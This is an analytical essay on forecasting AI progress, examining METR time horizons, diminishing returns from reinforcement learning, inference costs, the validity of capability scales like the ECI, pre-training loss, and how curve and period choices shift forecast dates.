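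A reanalysis of METR's data suggests that the later doublings in AI time horizons were harder than the earlier ones. If they had been easier, they might have hidden a flattening. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models took 21 months to go from 4 minutes (GPT-4) to about 40 (o1), with most of that gain in the easy range, and then only about a year to reach six hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth itself.

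These results rule out the ceilings that Ge and colleagues' fits imply, but a plateau could still come later. Anyone can refit a logistic curve to the new data and get a higher ceiling, and a defender of the two-part model can say that another breakthrough has arrived. Ge and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to judge whether one is likely. Unless those experts specify in advance what would count as a breakthrough, no amount of further growth can refute the model.

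### The diminishing returns of reinforcement learning

The case for flattening can also be based on the compute that goes into reasoning models, which doesn't require fitting an S-curve to time horizons. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord used two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Both show scores on the AIME mathematics competition, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against inference compute, which a model uses while it answers.

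A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Inference compute also added twice as much in log-odds (2.8 compared with 1.4), so the ceiling on scores doesn't explain the difference. In a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% to 88%, which is roughly consistent with this estimate.

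Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. Pre-training compute grew a hundredfold from each GPT model to the next, and he cites two estimates that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, its compute would have to grow a millionfold to match that gain.

Developers still got large gains with little extra compute because they had started with so little reinforcement learning. The table applies Ord's reasoning to successive tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, counting pre-training compute as 1.

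| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Ord estimates that each of these increases improves a model about as much as tripling its inference compute. The first increase raises training compute by 9%, while the last multiplies it by more than nine. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company had already reached the middle row, where reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training.

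In November 2025, Ord thought that other leading developers were not far behind, and he expected cheap scaling to end after another 10-fold or 100-fold increase. A month earlier, his *How Well Does RL Scale?* had allowed for only a 10-fold increase. He infers that o3 used about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and GPT-5 about 10 times as much as o3. OpenAI released these models about four months apart, so at that pace a further 100-fold increase would have been complete by about July 2026.

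Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions Ord's exchange rate because he read the slopes from a few points on charts without absolute compute figures and, more importantly, because better algorithms can change the slope. In one comparison, at much smaller scales than o1's, one method of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much as another from each tenfold increase in compute. A slope twice as steep would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost.

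The argument from a small base holds despite this objection. Whatever the exchange rate, developers can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning tenfold every few months once it dominates their training costs. But they could still make progress by improving their algorithms and spending more on pre-training. Ord's argument therefore supports a return to slower growth more than it supports a plateau.

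### Paying for longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to make good use of much longer reasoning. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the non-reasoning Anthropic model it was probably built from. Most of the improvement came from writing about 30 times as much text before answering. Developers pay for training once, but the longer reasoning costs money every time the model is used.

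Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimates these costs from a METR chart of how models' time horizons grow with spending. It divides the cost of a task by the time the task takes a person, which gives an hourly rate that can be compared with a software engineer's, about $120. At their cheapest, the AI models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, but the rates rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The longer task therefore cost roughly $240 and the shorter one $10, a 25-fold increase for a task less than three times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

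Ord calls this moderate evidence that unsustainable spending on inference drives part of METR's trend. He cautions that the chart covers only a few models, that he did not plot the costs against release dates, and that METR estimated some of OpenAI's prices and may have put them several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that longer tasks naturally take more work, for people as well as for AI. If a model does a task twice as long for twice the price, its cost relative to a person hasn't changed, and developers can repeat the gain. Progress is unsustainable only if it depends on spending a rising share of what a person would cost. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on this, but illustrates the point with invented data. Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning also lets models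 do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute.

Epoch AI's other reply is that high prices do not last. It estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of text) to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that prices for a given level of performance had fallen very quickly, though much of the progress at the frontier had come from more expensive models.

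At Epoch AI's rates, o3's $350 would fall below the human wage in six to eight months. The wait would grow if each new record were initially more expensive relative to human wages. Suppose the longest time horizon doubles every four months, its hourly cost triples each year, and the cost of a fixed capability falls fivefold a year. Each year then adds about eight months to the wait, and the affordable horizon doubles every 6.7 months instead of every four. Rising costs slow the affordable trend in this example, but it remains exponential.

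Prices may fall more slowly in future. Epoch AI notes that very small models may never become capable agents, and that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to score higher on benchmarks than their general ability warrants. The forum post *Agent economics* argues that lower prices would not help much anyway, because the cost of each success rises exponentially with task length. In the simplest version, a model's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life, which equals the model's 50% time horizon. A tenfold price cut then extends the longest task worth giving to the model by only 3.3 half-lives, whereas doubling the half-life doubles the length of that task. Long tasks therefore become affordable mainly if METR's trend of growing time horizons continues.

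METR has since measured cost directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon," the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and beyond those budgets people were cheaper. This fits Ord's account of diminishing returns, but the limit has risen with newer models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

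### Forecasts for 2027

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* uses the argument from a small base to forecast a slower pace. Its author expects the pace to return fully in 2027 to one doubling every seven months. Ord gives no rate, but his argument also implies slower growth once cheap scaling ends. The table shows how much the longest 50% time horizon would grow during 2027, with the rate Faisal reports for comparison. The last column assumes that five ECI points correspond to one doubling.

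| Forecast | Doubling time | Growth in horizon | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two S-curves and no new breakthrough | none | close to none | close to none |
| Return to the old pace | 7 months | 3.3-fold | about 9 points |
| Late-2026 pace continues | 3.6 months | 10-fold | about 17 points |

If Faisal's figure is right, the slowdown had not begun by November 2026. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* had earlier thought they saw a slowdown in the 80% horizon, which seemed to have returned to its old slope after o3, but Claude Mythos then more than doubled the record. Growth may still be slower on work that software cannot grade, as *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data.

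The ECI will probably be a clearer test than the time horizon. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers a 13-fold range, wider than the gap between the table's two forecasts of continued growth. ECI scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, so they can distinguish a gain of 9 points from one of 17.

Testing the cost arguments requires different evidence. If Epoch AI is right, a task that costs $1,000 at the end of 2026 should cost $100 to $200 a year later. If Ord is right, the cost of tasks at the longest measured horizon should double faster than the horizon. Both could happen at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage of compute will make the best models more expensive, while smaller, cheaper models quickly match what the best models can do today.

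## Whether any scale of capability can show the true shape

Forecasters who call progress steady, accelerating or flattening describe a curve on a particular scale, usually the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon. In an Effective Altruism Forum essay, Lewis argues that equal steps on these scales need not be equal steps in capability, so the curve may not show the true shape of progress.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

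An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race show who was faster, but the gap between first and second could be a hundredth of a second or a minute. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same amount everywhere. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples make sense. A runner who needs 20 seconds for 100 metres takes twice as long as one who needs 10.

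The type of scale determines which changes to the numbers preserve what they measure. On an interval scale, one can replace x with ax + b (where a is positive), as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a straight line stays straight. On an ordinal scale, one can apply any increasing function, which can change the shape of the curve completely. Suppose the best models of four successive years score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Raising 2 to the power of each score gives 2, 4, 8 and 16, while taking logarithms to base 2 gives 0, 1, 1.6 and 2. The order is the same in all three versions, but progress is steady in the first, accelerating in the second and slowing in the third. If the measurements establish only the order, they give no reason to prefer one version over the others.

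### Scores, Elo ratings and the ECI

A benchmark score is a ratio scale when it counts correct answers, but Lewis accepts it only as an ordinal measure of the skill behind them. Someone who gets six maths questions out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. The value of an extra point also depends on the task. An autopilot may be useless until it is almost perfect, whereas a system that attempted scientific breakthroughs could transform a field even if it very rarely succeeded.

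Elo ratings do better in one respect. They predict the chance that player A beats player B from the difference between their ratings, S:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one at any level, so equal steps multiply the odds of winning by the same factor. That is a good measure of skill at a game, where skill mostly consists of winning. Lewis objects to using it for work without an opponent. A model that outscores another in 99.9% of programming contests has odds of about 1,000 to one, but it isn't 1,000 times better at programming. The same problem arises even in chess, where the best engines never lose to people, yet few would call them infinitely better players.

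The ECI converts scores into capability with a similar formula, and the logistic curve in that formula determines how much capability a gain in score represents. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores equally well but assign different amounts of capability to the same gains. Lewis considers this a minor problem because replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives similar results (the correlation is about 0.97).

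The more serious problem is that Epoch AI assumes the curve relating score to general capability has the same shape for every benchmark and differs only in position and steepness. Lewis sees little reason why this should be true of chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks alike. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

Benchmark designers also write tasks that separate the current models, and since 2024 many of those tasks have tested maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Lewis found that benchmarks in the ECI released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as the older ones. The index may therefore have come to give more weight to what the newest models do best. If so, at least part of its faster rise since 2024 is an artefact of the choice of benchmarks.

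Lewis has not shown that this happened. Later, discussing the essay, Lewis expected the speed-up to remain under a different scoring curve, and to shrink only slightly if Epoch AI kept only benchmarks older than the models they test. Lewis also acknowledged that the abilities people care about may depend more on reasoning at higher levels, and that an index tilted towards reasoning would then still point in the right direction.

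### Time horizons as transformed scores

Time horizons have a true zero, and a doubling has an obvious meaning. But Lewis found that the logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks the model completes. The horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points.

The spacing of the tasks accounts for that figure. There are about 16 doublings between one second and 16 hours. If the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, a model whose horizon doubles can complete about another one-sixteenth of all the tasks, or 6%.

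A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from late 2025, illustrated the effect with three models. The last column of the table applies the 6-point rule to the same scores.

| Model | Share of METR's tasks completed | Horizon relative to o3, according to the commenter | Horizon relative to o3, at 6 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | about 1.5 | 1.6 |
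| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | about 3 | 2.8 |

A sceptic could say that a year of rapidly growing investment had raised scores by 9 percentage points, while an enthusiast could say of the same test results that it had tripled what AI can do. The commenter doubted the enthusiast's reading, since a person who completed 75% of the tasks would hardly be three times as good a software engineer as one who completed 65%.

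Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from people more than from AI. The time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty relative to the person's ability:

time ∝ e^(difficulty − ability).

Psychologists use models of this form for the time people take to answer test questions. If an AI model's ability rises by one unit a year, the difficulty of the tasks it can complete also rises by about one unit a year, and the time people need for those tasks grows 2.7-fold each year. Steady gains in ability would then appear as exponential growth in the horizon. The formula also means that the time a task takes depends on who does it. Lewis notes that, on tasks taken from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people METR hired.

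One of Lewis's examples is the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which raised the 50% horizon from 293 to 719 minutes. If hours measured capability, this one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research. The same would be true of any step that more than doubled the horizon, so the example is a good reason not to treat hours as units of capability, but it doesn't show that the logarithm of hours is the right unit.

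### Whether the logistic fit creates the exponential

*How to game the METR plot* argues more specifically that METR's exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from fitting a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. To test this, its author discarded the results on individual tasks, kept only each model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, and fixed the steepness parameter β at 0.7 for every model. The logarithm of the horizon still followed a straight line.

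Several readers then changed the fit. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line in the logarithm of task length. Growth was still exponential, though some of the fits were very poor and the error bars were huge. Another reader assumed no overall curve, estimated the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length, and kept every length at which a 50% rate was statistically possible. The resulting intervals were wider than METR's, but the trend was similar. The post's author then leaned towards thinking that the logistic curve did not matter.

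The METR employee attributed the exponential to three other facts. The tasks are spread over many doublings of length, models find longer tasks harder, and total scores have risen at a roughly constant rate. METR chose the first when it built the test, but the other two are findings that could have come out differently. If scores had stalled for a year, horizons would have stalled too, whatever curve METR fitted, so the trend is not a tautology. But the steady rise in scores becomes an exponential rise in hours mostly because of the choice of a logarithmic scale for task length.

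The post also suggested that the link between task length and difficulty depended on METR's shortest tasks, which take people less than a minute. When a reader repeated the calculation without them, the average success rate fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 points with them included. R² dropped from 0.83 to 0.51, but a METR researcher pointed out that a narrower range of lengths lowers R² even if the relationship is unchanged. For example, if every task took the same time, length could not explain any of the variation in success.

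The post's criticism of the sample size is stronger. Frontier models had horizons between one and four hours in 2025, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours and none of the six or so that take two to four hours, which lowered its estimated horizon to 59 minutes. A few tasks can therefore greatly change one model's estimated horizon, though they have much less effect on a six-year trend.

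### Forecasting without equal steps

A forecaster often doesn't need an interval scale. Suppose they want to predict when time horizons will reach 64 hours. Once they have chosen a curve, it reaches 64 hours on the same date whether the axis shows hours, the logarithm of hours or any other increasing function of hours.

The choice of scale affects the forecast date only if it changes which curve is fitted. If the time horizon grows from one hour to four in a year, a straight line in hours reaches 64 hours 21 years after the start, while a straight line in the logarithm reaches it after three. Which relationship has been stable is an empirical question, even if neither scale measures "true" capability. Past results can help to answer it, and a straight line in hours fits METR's record poorly.

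The reply works less well for milestones outside the test, such as an AI system that can replace a team of programmers. For these, the forecaster also needs a stable link between the horizon and the milestone. Human working time seems to help because employers already pay for work by the hour.

But longer horizons have not translated directly into more useful AI. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while the effect of AI on software engineers in METR's studies went from a 20% slowdown to a speedup of perhaps 20%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend predicted.

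One of METR's researchers, replying to *How to game the METR plot*, gave a reason to expect such a gap. A user whose AI model has twice the horizon needs to intervene half as often, but each time has to understand about twice as much code and more complicated failures. The researcher thought doubling the horizon might make work on tasks much longer than the horizon only about 1.2 times as fast. Lewis would rather have forecasters predict specific outcomes that have their own units, such as unemployment or the number of cyber incidents.

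### A change of slope on several scales

Changes of pace are harder to dismiss as products of the scale when they are sudden. If a measurement y is a smooth increasing function f of capability x, then

dy/dt = f′(x) · dx/dt.

Capability is the same just before and just after a sudden change of pace, so f′(x) is the same too. If the slope of x doubles overnight, so does the slope of y. But a gradual acceleration in x can disappear from y, because a suitable f can turn the curve into a straight line. With only a dozen or two noisy points, we can rarely tell whether a change was sudden.

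The scale itself could also put a kink in the trend. Lewis thinks METR's does, at the point where models finish the shortest quarter of the tasks and start to make progress on the longer ones. A long task is roughly a chain of short ones, so a small improvement on each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. Steady progress would therefore look faster once models reached the longer tasks.

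There is some evidence that one curve does not suit both short and long tasks. Counting the short tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed as passes in METR's fit lowers the model's time horizon by about 25%, even though its results have improved. Without those odd failures, the fitted curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

METR's suite moved to longer tasks much as the ECI moved to reasoning benchmarks, and both scales steepened in 2024. They may share an artefact, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index built from the second version of WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best. Models get five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Lewis points out that WeirdML is one benchmark with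 a shallow slope, so it does not switch from one kind of test to another. Both explanations predict a straight line.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, might show whether a kink in the trend comes from the scale or from a new training method, because they reach each level of capability later than the best closed models. A kink caused by the scale should appear at the same level of capability in both groups, whenever each group reaches it, while a kink caused by a new training method should appear when developers adopt the method.

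### Whether pre-training loss escapes the objection

A model's error in predicting text does not depend on the choice of benchmark tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed this error for the company's base models, which have had pre-training but no reasoning training. The test data come from OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training.

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how the loss, or log-perplexity, is calculated. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of e^(−0.99), or 37%.

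| Point in OpenAI's series | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Loss gives a different picture of AI progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then 7.1 times as fast, by 0.156 a year, after a breakpoint in February 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. Over that period, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from four minutes to about six hours. Loss did not reflect most of that progress because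 the progress came from step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI notes does not reduce a base model's loss.

Loss measures prediction on a scale with a fixed unit and a true zero, but equal reductions in loss are not equal gains in capability. OpenAI expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in intelligence as loss approaches its floor, which is set by the part of the text that no model could predict. Nobody knows where that floor is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 48% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only 25% if it is 0.3.

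Loss can even rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. The first gives the right option a probability of 60% every time, so it answers every question correctly, with an average loss of 0.51. The second gives the right option 99% on nine questions and 30% on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.13.

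Comparisons also depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Taylor and McCoy warn in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that different tokenizers systematically change perplexity. If a new tokenizer put 10% more text into each token, a model that predicted the text no better would have a loss about 10% higher. At GPT-4's level, that increase would be larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and critics are unsure whether its series corrects for this. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 base model with OpenAI's tokenizer and test data, and obtained 0.819.

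Forecasters have more reason to care whether a given loss keeps corresponding to the same capability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested this on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula using the base model's loss and the release date predicted the ECI with an R² of 0.90. But at a fixed loss, the ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. A forecaster who assumed that a given loss always meant the same ECI would underestimate the ECI by nearly 14 points after two years. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

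Loss is more useful as a check on the other scales. The steeper fall since February 2026 can't come from a switch to new benchmarks, and approaching a floor would have flattened the curve. Ord suspects a different artefact, since recent models train on more code and OpenAI measures their loss on code. Ivanov found that measuring loss on web text instead of code made little difference, but again only for open-weight models.

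A second scale also steepened at about the same time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace on a capability index doubled from October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The index is built from benchmark results, so it is unlikely to share an artefact with a loss on private code, although the two measures describe different companies. OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. Raschka would like to see the losses on private code plotted against training compute, which would help to show how much of the change came from larger training runs.

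## How far forecasts part when the curve or the period changes

After choosing a scale, a forecaster still has to choose which years to fit and what kind of curve to use. METR's time horizons are good data for measuring the effect of both choices, because METR publishes its results for each task and several people have refitted them.

### The years included in the fit

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, it reaches a target H on

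date = t₀ + T log₂(H/h),

where h is the horizon on the starting date t₀ and T is the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on 5 February 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away, since log₂(167/12) = 3.8. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away, and 125 working years are 14.3.

METR (2026) calculated the doubling time for three periods. The table applies each one to the same starting point.

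| Models included | Doubling time | Working month | Working year | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | February 2028 | January 2030 | October 2033 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | June 2027 | September 2028 | March 2031 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | January 2027 | November 2027 | July 2029 |

All three forecasts assume steady growth and differ only in how many older models they include. Yet the gap between the first and last is 13 months for a working month, about two years for a working year and more than four years for 125 years.

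These dates are approximate because METR published the doubling times before it corrected its curve fit in March 2026, while the 12-hour starting point includes the correction. The effect is probably small. If the correction lowered the estimate for the newest model in the fit by the full 20% and left the 2024 models unchanged, the shortest doubling time would rise from 88.6 to about 93 days, and the forecast date for reaching a working month would be about two weeks later.

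Sampling error also matters less than the choice of period. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which means the forecast time horizon reaches one working month between March and October 2027.

Changing the tasks can have a similar effect. With METR's older task suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and the trend would reach a working month in October 2027 instead of June. The newer suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

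Data from recent years reflects current training methods better but covers fewer models. When Kwa and colleagues left out the models from 2023 in their exploratory work, the doubling time fell from about six months to about three, so they extended their record back to 2019. This gave them a more stable slope, but later models improved faster than it predicted.

New measurements do not quickly show which line is right. On 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest results, the three lines stood at 33, 55 and 114 hours. Faisal reports a working week for recent models, which falls between the first two. But the lines differ by a factor of only 3.5 after nine months, while METR's interval for their starting point, Claude Opus 4.6, covers a 13-fold range. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*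 (2026), METR has added tasks that take people far longer than its old ones. Longer tasks should help narrow these intervals, provided that METR can estimate the human times well.

### Four shapes fitted to the same results

The forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* varies the shape of the curve instead of the period. It reanalyses METR's results with a Bayesian model, which starts from stated beliefs about the unknown quantities and updates them using the data.

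METR first estimates a horizon for each AI model and then fits a line to the horizons. The reanalysis does both steps at once, using the same item response formula as the ECI but with single tasks in place of whole benchmarks. It assumes that difficulty is a linear function of the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount for each task, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty, whereas METR's formula treats them as equally hard.

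The author then tried four curves for ability over time. A straight line gives the horizon a constant doubling time, estimated at 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). A quadratic makes each doubling shorter than the last. A power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. The table shows when each curve reaches horizons of one month and 125 years at 50% success. The author associates the 125-year horizon with the automated coder in the AI Futures Project's model.

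| Ability over time | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
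| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The straight-line and quadratic forecasts differ by 10 months at the first milestone and by 31 months at the second. The saturating curve levels off before reaching either milestone.

The straight line is best compared with the other curves in this table, not with the earlier forecasts. Its doubling time is almost the same as METR's figure since 2023, but its dates are 15 or 16 months later. Since the delay is about the same at both milestones, it comes from a different starting level or definition of a month. For example, counting a month as 730 clock hours instead of 167 working hours would make the dates about nine months later. The reanalysis also included no model newer than GPT-5.2, which had about half the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

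The author compared the four curves by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. A curve's score for each left-out result is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that result. The total scores differ by at most about 6 points. METR's newer data set has at least 3,000 combinations of model and task, so the difference is at most about 0.002 points per combination. The author treats the curves as tied.

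### Why the choice falls to prior belief

Thousands of results give much less information about the shape of the trend than their number suggests. Most of them help to determine how hard each task is and how able each model is. The shape depends on how ability changes across about 15 models over less than three years.

An invented example shows how hard it can be to detect a curve in such a record. Two horizons start at 10 minutes. After t years, the steady one has doubled 3t times and the accelerating one 2.4t + 0.3t² times. The forecaster has measurements for the first two years.

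| Year | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 80 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 2 | 11 hours | 11 hours |
| 3 | 85 hours | 159 hours |
| 4 | 4 working months | 22 working months |
| 5 | 2.7 working years | 62 working years |

Within the record, the curves never differ by more than 19%, which is less than METR's error bars, usually about a factor of two in each direction. The curves don't differ by a factor of two until 13 months after the record ends, but three years after it ends they differ 23-fold.

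By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two curves after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better one curve predicted the data than the other. If both predicted it about equally well, the odds barely change. Suppose one forecaster gives the straight line in the reanalysis an 80% chance and the quadratic 20%, while another reverses the two figures. Their average dates for the 125-year horizon are January 2032 and June 2030. Both use the same data and statistical model, so the 19-month difference comes entirely from their initial beliefs.

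In an extreme case of this, the author fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date, and the estimated date hardly moved from the author's initial guess.

The fit gave no support to a downward bend in the power law, in which doublings would take longer and longer. The support for an upward bend is weaker than it looks, because the result assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model whose ability rose steadily would cross that range unusually fast, so its horizon growth would seem to speed up and then slow down.

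A METR researcher replied that the older models, back to GPT-2, should help separate the curves, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. When the author added those models, the curves' scores came even closer together, within about 3 points. The longer record also has a visible kink around 2024 that none of the four smooth curves follows well. The author did not fit a line with a breakpoint.

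### A hyperbola that seemed to win

Forecasters can also create a difference between curves by accident. In 2025, soon after METR measured GPT-5, a forum user compared an exponential with a hyperbola of the form

h = A / (t₁ − t)^q,

which becomes infinite at the date t₁. The hyperbola fitted much better. It also implied that time horizons would become infinite in November 2025 if q was 1, in May 2026 if q was 2, and in November 2026 if q was 3.

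Another user checked the code and found that the comparison favoured the hyperbola. The first user had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and had then compared the two curves' errors on the horizons. The second user refitted each curve to both the horizons and their logarithms, with q = 2 for the hyperbola.

| Curve | Fitted to | Total squared error on the horizons |
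|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | horizons | 0.21 |
| Exponential | logarithms | 1.29 |
| Exponential | horizons | 0.11 |
| Hyperbola | logarithms | 6.9 |

The original comparison was between the first two rows, where the hyperbola appears to fit better by a factor of six. When both curves are fitted the same way, the exponential fits better, by a factor of two on the horizons and five on their logarithms. The first user accepted the correction. Ge and colleagues' comparison of their S-curve with METR's exponential has the same weakness.

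In the original fits, the hyperbola's error kept falling as q rose to 40. Over a short record, a hyperbola with a large q and a distant t₁ is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so the improvement was already evidence for the exponential. The forecast dates have also passed without the horizon becoming infinite.

The correction left open whether growth would remain exponential. The second user also tried a double exponential, which looked almost identical on the existing data but predicted much faster growth, and an S-curve, which fitted equally well by eye but predicted much slower growth. Treating the curves equally removed one curve's apparent advantage and left the same uncertainty that the Bayesian reanalysis found.

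### One breakpoint in METR's series

Choosing a period is much like choosing a breakpoint, because a forecaster who fits only the models since 2024 assumes that older ones follow a different trend. Kwa and colleagues recommended formally testing for such a change if the faster growth continued.

A forum user later ran such a test on METR's record-setting models. The user used BIC, as Epoch AI did for the ECI, to compare a single straight line through the logarithms of the horizons with a line that changes slope once. The second line has two more parameters, the second slope and the date of the change. With 15 models, it has the better BIC only if it reduces the squared error by at least 30%.

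The broken line fitted better. To check that this result did not depend on a few models, the user dropped a random fifth of them several thousand times and concluded that the broken line still clearly fitted better. The median of the resulting breakpoints was in late April 2024, and half fell between late February and early May of that year. The earliest 5% were at the start of 2023 or before.

This is reasonable evidence that one slope does not describe the whole record. It is weaker evidence about when the slope changed, because any two of the reduced samples share most of their models and so tend to agree. Epoch AI's test on METR's horizons put the change in October 2024, about six months later, which moves it from well before the first reasoning models to just after them. A reader with long experience of broken-line fits had warned that the location of the bend is often unstable.

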